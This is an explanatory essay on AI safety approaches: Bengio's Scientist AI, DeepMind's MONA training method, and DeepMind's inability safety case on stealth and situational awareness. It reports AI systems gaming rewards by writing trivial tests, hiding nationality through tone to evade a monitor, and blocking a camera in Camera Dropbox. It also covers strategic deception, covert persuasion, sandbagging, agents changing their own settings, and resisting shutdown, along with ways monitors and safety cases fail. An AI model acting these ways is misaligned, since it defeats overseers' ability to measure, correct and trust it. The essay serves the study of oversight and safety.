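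They have not measured either number, and C is the easier one to doubt. If the features that training favours happened to correlate with a dangerous goal, C could be very large even if nobody had rewarded that goal.

### A drug-discovery programme

Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI will speed up research. Suppose a compound kills a parasite in a dish but fails in mice. Scientist AI gives a 50% probability to the theory that the liver breaks the compound down too quickly, and 50% to the theory that the compound never reaches the infected tissue. An experiment that would come out positive 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other would provide, on average, about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is correct, out of a possible 1 bit. An experiment with the same expected result under both theories would provide none.

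A separate network would propose experiments, favouring those likely to provide more information. It would learn from outcomes simulated with the world model, so it would not need rewards from a real laboratory. People would then run the experiments and add the results to the data.

Other researchers are already automating the rest of the cycle. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of ARIA, a British research funding agency, describe systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. In Albert, a test system that ARIA (2026) built, a component called the Director chooses which hypothesis to test next, whereas a person would choose with Scientist AI. The table compares the two approaches for the parasite drug, with entries inferred from the published designs.

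| Step | With Scientist AI | With an autonomous agent | Extra work for a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease and the acceptable side effects | Person | Person | No |
| Propose and weigh theories | Scientist AI | Agent | No |
| Propose experiments | Scientist AI | Agent | No |
| Choose one, given its cost and risks | Person | Agent | Yes |
| Order materials and run it | Person | Agent with laboratory robots | Yes |
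| Prepare for experiments a year away | Person | Agent | Yes |
| Decide whether to begin a trial in patients | Person | Person | No |

How much the extra steps slow the work depends on how long the experiments take. Say a person needs four hours to choose and set up each one. If each experiment then runs for five days, a hundred in sequence take 500 days with an agent and about 517 with a person, or 3% longer. If a robot gets each result in two hours, the person makes the series three times as long. The person could approve twenty experiments at once, but then couldn't use the early results to choose the later experiments.

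Bengio and colleagues would allow narrow agents to operate laboratory equipment, with Scientist AI checking their actions. That could recover much of the lost time. It would also bring back an agent, though one with little knowledge of anything outside the laboratory.

Preparing for distant experiments is harder to replace. The network that proposes experiments scores each one by how much information its own result would provide, but some of the most valuable steps provide none at first, such as spending a year breeding mice whose livers work like human ones. A person would have to think of that plan, and could then ask Scientist AI how likely it was to lead to useful results. Good predictions could therefore make up for much of the missing planning, but not all of it.

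### Checking agents and designing safer ones

Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to act as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. The 2026 version compares the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it does nothing, since doing nothing can also be harmful.

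This use assumes that the customer keeps a system that plans and acts. The customer loses only the actions that the guardrail blocks, plus the time and money spent on checking. Bengio said in remarks quoted by TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If checking cost as much as the agent's own work, the company that He and colleagues studied would pay about $1,700 a month per developer instead of $856. The higher figure is still only 11% of the assumed $15,000 monthly cost of employing a developer. But someone would first have to pay to train a guardrail at the scale of the leading models.

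False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one action in 100,000 is harmful, and that the guardrail stops 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It would stop about a thousand harmless actions for every harmful one. A business would soon raise the threshold for blocking or approve the blocked actions without reading them. If more accurate probabilities cut the false alarms to one in 10,000 harmless actions, the guardrail would stop about ten harmless actions for every harmful one, few enough for a person to review. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether a guardrail would be enough against an agent that hides its goals.

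The remaining proposed use is research on safer AI. A lack of goals is desirable here, because an untrusted agent helping to write its successor could insert a hidden back door. Researchers who relied on Scientist AI would still have to do work that an agent could do for them, such as writing code and running tests. A laboratory that let agents do this work would probably move faster, but it would risk building something it could not trust.

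Even this research may lead people to build agents. One question Bengio and colleagues want it to answer is whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, which they think might be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one. Of the proposed uses, only assisting scientists could replace agents.

### What LawZero has built and measured

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. TRT World put its initial funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts it at $40 million, perhaps the same sum in Canadian dollars. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026. It aimed first to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models, and its managers had not decided what the eventual product would be. That month LawZero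 (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. As of November 2026, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Most of LawZero's published work on Scientist AI is theoretical. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from people's claims, but does not provide an algorithm for it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement LawZero released with the paper, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, and it proposes experiments to test them. LawZero also claims there that accuracy and safety do not trade off. That claim covers only the predictor, which could be worth less to a customer than an agent even if it were perfectly accurate.

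The measurements on LawZero's *Research* page come from existing language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for situational awareness because one of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers use during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. But the experiment did not test Scientist AI, and the page gives no figures for how accurately Scientist AI predicts events or detects harmful actions. How much usefulness it gives up can so far only be inferred from its design.

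Early products may not settle the question either. The 2025 plan was to fine-tune an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people, into the first guardrails. Strong sales of such a guardrail would show that companies will pay to have their agents checked, but not that they would accept a system without goals in place of an agent. In an interview reported by Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

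### Ways the planning could return

Carlsmith's point that a forecaster may do better if it plans its own inquiry applies to Scientist AI. Someone asking why a company's sales have fallen would want the system to find the right records and decide which explanations deserve more thought. The 2026 design gives part of this job to an Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements that might help answer a question. The predictor then estimates how likely each is to be true. Ordinary program code, which people can inspect, handles searches and other tools. This answers much of Carlsmith's objection, because the system can investigate without any reward for steering the world. But the more of the inquiry the code directs, the more the whole system resembles an agent. Bengio and colleagues do not extend their safety result to agents built on top of the predictor.

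A user can also build an agent deliberately. A short program could query the predictor for the action most likely to raise a company's profits, carry it out, add the result to the next query, and repeat. The program would supply the memory and the goal that the predictor lacks. Bengio and colleagues accept that users could do this, on purpose or by accident, and propose to screen questions and answers with a guardrail, restrict and secure access to the system, and back these measures with law. But anyone who has their own copy of the model can remove the guardrail, so in practice, keeping the system from becoming an agent depends on who controls the copies.

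Competition would make the problem worse. A company selling the predictor alone might have to compete with one that runs the same predictor in a loop as an agent. Building a reliable agent takes more than a short program, but it should cost far less than training the predictor. Unlike a system that never learned to write software or run a business, Scientist AI would already have most of the expensive abilities an agent needs.

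The resulting agent might still be safer than today's agents, because people could read its goal in the code. LawZero is researching agentic extensions, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, would be a good starting point for safer agents. They also warn that asking for plans likely to achieve a goal could bring back the dangers of reward maximisation. For example, the plan most likely to raise reported profits might involve deceiving the auditor, even if the predictor had no stake in the company.

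People can supply the missing agency themselves, without any program, so removing the system's goals does little to prevent this kind of misuse. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon already has a goal and the ability to act, and may lack only the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues list this among the ways people could misuse Scientist AI, along with propaganda to influence elections. The 2026 safety case leaves misuse out of its scope.

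Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University, holds that prediction accounts for most of the intellectual work AI does, although relying on tools alone would give up some economic benefit. If he is right, a system like Scientist AI would keep most of AI's value to researchers, but also most of its value to people designing weapons.

His view doesn't settle how much economic benefit would be lost, because intellectual work doesn't always produce a matching amount of economic value. In Sytsma's model, agents add to the economy mainly by increasing the number of workers, and an adviser that needs a person to act on its advice adds none. An insurer with a perfect adviser could still settle only as many claims as its staff could process. Giving up agents would therefore lose little economic benefit where progress depends on understanding something better, such as why a drug fails in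 mice, and much more where a lot of routine work needs doing.

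## MONA: training a model without rewarding multi-step plans

Routine work needs systems that act, so some researchers keep the agent and change how developers train it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose one such method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Under MONA, training never rewards an agent for the later results of its actions. Instead, an overseer (a person or another model) judges in advance how useful each action looks for the future. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but training encourages only plans whose steps look good to the overseer.

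### How credit for later rewards teaches unwanted plans

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it as well as its own. At step t, training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest average value of

r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r_T.

Here r_t is the reward for the current step, T is the last step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A chess program needs credit for later rewards because giving up the queen may win the game ten moves later.

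Training on the same sum can also reward tampering. In Cohen's warehouse example, the agent might spend a morning breaking into the scoring system. It would earn nothing that morning, but ordinary training would credit the break-in with every false score that followed. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high reward through two or more steps, each necessary but none sufficient alone. MONA addresses only this kind, not single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user.

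It replaces the long sum with

r_t + A_t,

where A_t is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Foresight is still there, but it comes from the overseer's understanding, and the agent gets no credit for discovering what pays off later. The overseer may ask the agent to explain itself or spend weeks researching the question, but must not look at what the action actually led to.

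Suppose an agent that orders stock for a shop can spend $100 today on something that will bring in $1,000 next month, while its best alternative earns $50 today. With γ at 1, ordinary training values the first option at $900. Under MONA, the agent learns to choose it if the overseer expects it to bring in $1,000, or even $200. If she expects nothing from it, it counts as a loss of $100 and the agent learns to avoid it. This is true whether the $1,000 would come from a clever deal with a supplier or from falsified accounts. MONA can therefore discourage a harmful scheme that nobody has noticed, but it also discourages good plans when the overseer doesn't see their benefit.

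### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments, which they built so that cheating would be rewarded. Two of these used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had only two steps. In those two, the methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted towards the first action.

In Test-driven Development, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code to pass them. A second model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but is not told to consider how much of the problem the tests cover. The reward for the code is the share of the tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a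 list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Ordinary training led to higher scores on the model's own tests, but MONA led to higher scores on good tests the model had not seen.

The researchers had told Gemini to be a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems to leave room for improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence that MONA can teach a strong programmer anything new.

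In Loan Applications, the model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so the best average score without nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

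Ordinary training produced a nearly perfect score, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone instead, describing an English applicant's finances more harshly than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference.

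Camera Dropbox is a game on a grid of sixteen squares in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. Using data that Google DeepMind released, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final cheating rates of 91.5% for the ordinarily trained agent and 0% for the MONA agent.

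| Environment | Ordinary training: apparent result | Ordinary training: intended result | MONA: apparent result | MONA: intended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven Development | Higher score on its own tests | Lower score on unseen tests | Lower score on its own tests | Higher score on unseen tests |
| Loan Applications | Close to 1 | Decisions depend on nationality | About 0.4, the best fair score | Nationality has no effect |
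| Camera Dropbox | Nearly 2 when it cheats | Intended behaviour in 7.7% of games | Nearly 1 | Intended behaviour in 99.9% of games |

The team also built an auction game in which two agents could profit by taking turns winning at very low prices. Agents given ordinary training never settled on that strategy, so MONA had nothing to prevent, and the team left the game out of its main results.

### What the developer gives up

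In the programming experiment, MONA made the model more useful, because a customer would have preferred its code. The loan experiment shows how MONA could make a model less useful. It lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points, as intended, because the extra accuracy came from nationality. But MONA would also not have taught the model to include in its summary a legitimate clue that the overseer had never considered, such as a spending pattern that predicts repayment. The 30-point drop isn't an estimate for other tasks, because the researchers chose the figure when they made up the data.

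Two theorems in the paper relate how well the agent performs to the quality of the overseer. If A_t equals the true future value of each action under the best possible plan, MONA finds that plan. If A_t equals the value of each action when an expert takes over afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. A MONA agent could therefore be more useful than the perfect imitators of people that Cohen would exempt from his ban.

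The loss in performance should be greater where the overseer can't recognise the best plan. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A human overseer would probably have scored it badly, and MONA would then have discouraged it. Ordinary training was safe for AlphaGo because the rules of Go define winning exactly. In business or politics, a baffling move that scores well might be brilliant, or it might exploit a fault in the scoring. For most of the coding work described earlier, a good programmer can recognise a sensible next step, so the loss may be small. It is likely to be larger in long-range strategy, as it would be under Cohen's ban.

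An overseer's ordinary mistakes should matter less. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, then approves going back and clicking the booking link. The agent is slower than it should be but still books the table.

Developers can recover some performance by letting rewards from a few steps ahead count. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made up for an unreliable overseer, but it also made cheating more likely. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the researchers could lengthen the horizon further before cheating appeared. A developer working on real tasks would not know how many steps the easiest cheat takes, and a more capable agent might need fewer steps.

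In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that the method will often produce an agent that looks worse by the developer's own scores. When a commenter asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to cheat on, the team replied that it had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work. The loss of usefulness on everyday work therefore remains unmeasured.

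### Scoring steps and scoring results

Outcome-based training scores the final result, such as whether a finished program runs, while process-based training scores the steps along the way. Scoring steps doesn't prevent multi-step hacking by itself. In the loan experiment, ordinary training also penalised the model for mentioning nationality in its summary, and the model learned to hide it because the reward for the decision still counted towards the summary. MONA requires scores for each step and also stops later scores from counting towards earlier steps.

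The scores must also not depend on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based their approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through tone again. A developer who tries to improve an overseer by letting it check the results may therefore bring back the behaviour MONA is meant to prevent.

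In an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, another of the researchers, why MONA would discourage trivial tests at all, since ten correct but trivial tests should score as well as ten thorough ones. Lindner answered that the model scoring the tests probably has a slight preference for thorough ones, although its instructions mention only correctness. The team did not run the experiment with a score for correctness alone.

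An example with invented scores shows why a slight preference is enough. Suppose the reward for tests has a tenth of the weight of the reward for code. Thorough tests score 0.95 and trivial ones 0.90, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. In ordinary training, the thorough tests lead to a total reward of 0.095 + 0.6 and the trivial ones to 0.09 + 1, so training favours the trivial tests. MONA leaves the later reward for code out of the reward for writing tests, so it favours the thorough ones, by 0.095 to 0.09. But if the two kinds of test scored the same, MONA would favour neither, and the outcome would depend on the model's habits before training. MONA therefore needs an overseer who rates the first step of a cheat at least slightly below honest work, even if she doesn't know why.

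Filan also raised a 2020 argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a reader approves each paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. If the reader misjudges where the book is going, her approval can reward the early steps of a harmful plan, such as writing propaganda. MONA doesn't remove this danger. The paper's analysis shows that the agent loses the incentive to influence later rewards but keeps an incentive to influence the approval it gets now. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single step is easier to judge than a long series and gives the agent fewer ways to mislead. Their argument depends on steps being small enough for the overseer to understand, and with very capable agents the steps may have to be very small.

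Heath began testing a less perfect overseer by replacing the original one in Camera Dropbox with a model that had learned to judge actions from examples. In his best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what was intended in only 11.9% of games. He attributes the low rate mainly to too little training, since the run had 1,536 steps and the original experiments had about a million. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much using a learned overseer reduces performance. His overseer also learned from examples of cheating, which a developer would not have for a cheat that nobody had discovered.

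### Why developers have not adopted it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of January 2025 with MONA. They thought reward hacking could do only limited harm at that point, and that developers should improve their monitoring first. No developer is publicly known to have trained a deployed agent with MONA since then. A commenter on the blog post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it produced capable agents. Farquhar and colleagues replied that it often lowers the measured reward, and that there was not yet much serious reward hacking to prevent. The core team has since moved on to other work.

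Commercial incentives favour ordinary training as long as developers compete on measured results. Developers can score a coding agent's work cheaply by running tests, whereas MONA needs a judgement at every step. For a job with 200 steps, the developer would pay for 200 judgements instead of one, though another model could make most of them. In the programming experiment, the model with the better apparent score was the worse programmer. A company could notice that if it had reliable tests of its own, but would choose the wrong model if it relied on the training score.

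### Does success at long tasks require wanting something?

MONA might not separate long-range ability from dangerous goals. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the two go together. If he is right, a MONA agent will either fail at long tasks or behave as if it wants something.

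He means "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which concerns only what a system does. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender does not want to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to say that it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

Long tasks involve surprises, so the initial plan will rarely work unchanged. A system that switched targets at every obstacle would seldom reach its original one, so a system that reliably succeeds must keep returning to some target. Soares adds, with less supporting argument, that this target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people want good meals and friends, and they invented birth control. He also argues that a system very good at removing obstacles will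 treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

The claim about returning to a target is nearly true by definition, as Soares suggests, but it doesn't establish the danger. A navigation app finds a new route after every wrong turn, so in his sense it wants to reach the destination, but it drops that destination as soon as the driver enters another. The danger comes from a system that would also try to stop people from changing its target.

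MONA is an attempt to build agents more like the navigation app. Suppose an agent helps to manage a two-year bridge project, and an engineer approves or rejects each day's actions during training. If a supplier fails, she approves of finding another, and if the client cancels, she approves of stopping. The agent would learn to persist while the project was wanted, and training would never reward it for keeping the project going against her wishes. Together they would keep returning to the target, but she would set it. A critical review posted under Soares's essay names process-based training as a possible way out of his argument, though the reviewer doubts that it is practical.

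The experiments provide little evidence on whether this would work for long tasks. The two language-model environments have only two steps and almost no surprises. A game of Camera Dropbox can last up to 50 steps, but the researchers computed the overseer's approval from a strategy that had already solved the game. The approval therefore already reflected the long-range planning, and the agent only had to follow it. This result is consistent with both Soares's claim and the hopes for MONA. Stronger evidence would be a MONA agent doing about as well as an ordinary one on a job that lasted weeks and included obstacles the overseer had not foreseen. The rising time horizons measured by METR suggest that agents could soon attempt such jobs, but nobody has yet reported this comparison.

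The experiments also don't show whether a MONA agent would acquire goals its developers did not intend. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent might think about its own goals and take a single action that commits its future self to them, even though training never rewarded this. The agent may also work without the overseer after training, and nobody knows how closely it would keep to actions she would have approved.

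Some evidence supports the part of Soares's argument about obstacles. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2025 study, used simple exercises to measure abilities such as persistence and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on one adaptability exercise correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. The results are preliminary, and much of the correlation could arise because more capable models tend to do better at most things. An agent that recovers well from a failed repair may still stop as soon as its user asks it to.

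## Google DeepMind's case that a model lacks situational awareness

Developers would use MONA to produce an agent with no reason to scheme, but would find it hard to prove they had succeeded. An inability safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a model could not cause a certain harm even if it tried. It relies on the model lacking a capability, so developers do not need to establish the model's motives.

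Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such a case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Two of them, David Lindner and Rohin Shah, also worked on MONA. The case concerns severe harm from scheming, which means pursuing misaligned objectives covertly and strategically.

### The argument

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, divide the argument into two steps. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had at least basic situational awareness and was as good at stealth (getting round oversight) as the most skilled humans. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or both of these abilities, so it could not cause severe harm this way, whatever it wanted. A bank clerk who hoped to embezzle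 money would likewise need to know how the bank checks its accounts and be good enough at deception to get past the checks.

Google DeepMind bases the stealth requirement on a comparison between models and its employees. Ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar supervision should need similar skill to sabotage it.

The argument needs only one of the two abilities to be missing, so it still holds if the developer is wrong about the other. If a developer is 80% sure that a model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and the two judgements are independent, the developer can be 96% sure that at least one ability is missing. But a model that deliberately did badly on the tests would undermine both judgements, and a 10% chance of that would lower the developer's confidence from 96% to about 86%.

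Google DeepMind relied on the same argument for a later model, Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. The company accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. Since the testers had already seen some deception, the argument depended mainly on the model lacking these abilities. Yet Google DeepMind called this part of its work exploratory and set no explicit rule for when a result would make the risk unacceptable.

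### Sixteen tests

Google DeepMind measures stealth with five tests and situational awareness with eleven. In mid-2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* listed only seven awareness tests, so the company probably added the others later. All of the tests measure what a model can do when it attempts a task, not how often it would use these abilities.

In the stealth tests, the model pursues a hidden objective and tries not to raise suspicion. For example, it may work as a customer-support agent that could finish faster by breaking the rules, while another program occasionally checks on it.

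In most of the awareness tests, the model works as an agent on a computer where it can read and change its own settings. One test requires a longer answer than those settings allow. The model succeeds only if it identifies its own settings as the source of the limit and changes them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro generally failed the awareness tests and did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests. Phuong and colleagues concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

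### What the external reviewers found

Barrett and five colleagues each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case. They rated the evidence on a five-point scale from strong support to evidence against. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models do not reliably show the behaviours these awareness tests measure. They found only weak support for the claim that matters for safety, that the models lack the basic situational awareness they would need in real use. Their ratings for stealth were the same.

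One reason is that the awareness tests resemble each other. In nine of the eleven, the model must notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a settings file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model without situational awareness fails each test 95% of the time, while a model that has it but is clumsy with tools fails 60% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks situational awareness by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds by nearly 160, but three would multiply them by only about 4.

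The clumsy model also illustrates another of the reviewers' objections, that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to awareness. It may know about the limit but give up too soon, lack the skill to change the file, or decide not to act. The tests record only what the model does, so the results don't show which of these happened.

Most of the tests also last a single session, whereas a model inside a company may have a memory, retrieve documents and work with the same people for months. Over that time, it may well learn things it didn't know at first, such as who approves payments. Barrett and colleagues point out that instructions, tool outputs and stored notes could give a model much of the knowledge it failed to work out for itself in the tests.

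They also found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported Google DeepMind's claim, and that two others counted slightly against it. In one of the tests that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires much stealth. Two faulty software releases caused heavy losses without staff at either company having to hide anything. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a bad code release at the trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million.

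These examples are less damaging to the case than they first appear, because both were accidents and the reasoning in Phuong and colleagues' paper concerns scheming, although its main claim covers any severe harm. The Knight Capital loss was also less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers use as a threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike is still a fair warning, because a misaligned model with permission to send out such an update might need to deceive only one reviewer once.

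The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had these abilities. It applies the standards of industries such as aviation, where a safety case supports a decision to put something into use. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its case that way. They also praise the company for publishing its argument and tests, which made it possible to check them.

A developer can make its safety case depend less on a model's lack of abilities by adding other arguments. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) combines evidence that a model is weak at deception on complex tasks with evidence that it has no consistent dangerous goals, and adds monitoring. Anthropic says it lacks high confidence that its tests brought out the model's full abilities. If they did not, the case would have to rely more on the evidence about goals, the kind of evidence that an inability argument was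 supposed to make unnecessary.

### How newer models score

Google DeepMind has repeated the tests on newer models. Its model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the results for that model in a mode where it reasons for longer.

| | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Solved 3 of 11 tests | Nearly 100% success on three tests that no earlier model had solved consistently; inconsistent on others |
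| Stealth | Solved 1 of 4 tests | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |
| Company's conclusion | Below the critical level | Below the threshold for an early warning |

(The table in the Gemini 3 Pro report counts four stealth tests, although the report elsewhere mentions five.)

By the company's own standard, the argument still held in February 2026, because stealth had not improved and the argument requires only one missing ability. But it was weaker than before. In the earlier example, if the developer's confidence that the model lacks awareness fell from 80% to 40%, its confidence that at least one ability was missing would fall from 96% to 88%. The argument would then depend largely on the stealth tests, only two of which the reviewers found informative.

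Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved at work that customers would pay for, scoring 33.5% on APEX-Agents, a set of long professional tasks, compared with 18.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. This fits what Barrett and colleagues call a fundamental concern, that between rounds of testing the developer is working hard to add many of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. It does not prove that better awareness caused the improvement. Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold only for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors, within about four months.

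Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets out what happens when the argument no longer holds. The earlier framework had two levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) described as warning levels for when a model starts to think deceptively. The new one replaces them with a single level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when the company can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The definition is almost the same as that of the lower old level, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached two months earlier.

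Once a model reaches the new level, Google DeepMind will periodically reassess the risk from misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The company can therefore rely on the model's lack of dangerous motives when it can no longer rely on a lack of capability. The framework doesn't require it to remove the awareness or stop developing the model.

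So Google DeepMind has given up very little usefulness to make the safety case, because it only reported that situational awareness had not yet appeared. Users would lose something only if a developer withheld that awareness from a model to keep the argument valid. Competition might discourage developers from doing this because, according to the framework, some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

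### Why training produces this awareness

In a talk, *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2023) argues that developers will find it hard to hold back situational awareness because training rewards it. Cotra first points out that a model's own training, its developers and the people who rate its answers are all part of the world. A model that understands them can better predict what it will see, so training pushes it towards that understanding.

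People also prefer models that know something about themselves. Cotra gives the example of a model that finished training in 2022. If someone asks it about an event in 2023, admitting that it doesn't know is more helpful than inventing an answer, so developers train it to do that. She expects developers to tell models more and more about their circumstances, because this usually makes them more valuable.

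A member of Cotra's audience suggested keeping a model from knowing whether it was in training. Cotra agreed that this could be an important means of control, but she doubted that developers could convince a widely used model in 2025 that it was still in training in 2023. She thought they would have to remove every sign of what had happened since, including the model's own effects.

She explains why awareness tends to grow, but not how much each part of it is worth. A developer could leave out the parts that matter little to customers, and the five parts below differ a good deal in how much they matter. The judgements about their value rest mainly on what the work requires, because sales figures do not separate the parts.

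### What products need a model to know

Almost every agent needs information about its tools and limits. Without it, a coding agent would hand over untested code when it could have run tests, or waste time trying to download files when it had no internet access. Developers can supply much of this information in the model's instructions, so the model does not have to be good at inferring it. But an agent would be much less useful if developers withheld the information altogether.

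A model's limits include the limits of its knowledge. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and can flag exactly those 30, a person has to check only the flagged answers instead of all 100. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, included this skill in a test that compared 18 models, none released after 2025, with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. Most of the models did markedly worse than people on self-awareness, the category that contains this skill, so products still have room to improve.

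This kind of knowledge is useful and dangerous in the same situation. In the Google DeepMind test with the short output limit, a helpful agent would use its knowledge of the limit to deliver its answer in several parts, while the agent that passes the test uses the same knowledge to change its own settings. A developer could prevent the second response by making the settings read-only, which would reduce the agent's usefulness to customers far less than keeping it unaware of its limits would.

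Knowing how much more text it can take in helps a model mainly on long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. Gemini 3.1 Pro can take in up to a million tokens, but its performance declines well before that. On one test of long-text understanding, it averages 84.9% with 128,000 tokens and scores 26.3% with a million. An agent that knows how full its context is can save its notes and start afresh before it begins to lose track, rather than risk running out of room halfway through a repair. The surrounding program can give the agent this number at every step without revealing anything about who is supervising it. A customer who only wants short answers would hardly notice if the developer left the number out.

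Memory of past sessions is useful for work that continues over days or weeks. A support agent, for example, should remember that a customer has already tried restarting the router. But a model could also gradually learn from this memory which of its actions people check, the kind of awareness that Barrett and colleagues say the tests miss. A developer can store memories outside the model, where people could delete any notes about the agent's supervisors and keep the customer's history. Removing memory completely would do more harm to a long project than to a job that ends in one session. Users could make up for part of the loss by supplying the relevant history themselves, as they would with Scientist AI.

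Customers need to know little about how a model was trained beyond its knowledge cutoff date, which a developer can put in the instructions. They do not need the model to know how its raters think or what it was rewarded for. The main exceptions are AI researchers, who may want help with those subjects. A developer could filter such material out of the training data, as it might with hazardous biology, but a capable model might still infer some of it from the remaining data.

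### Whether someone is testing it

Most customers have even less use for a model that can detect when someone is testing it. If a programmer wants an agent to delete records freely because the database is a disposable copy, she can tell the agent so. It does not have to be good at detecting tests that people are trying to conceal.

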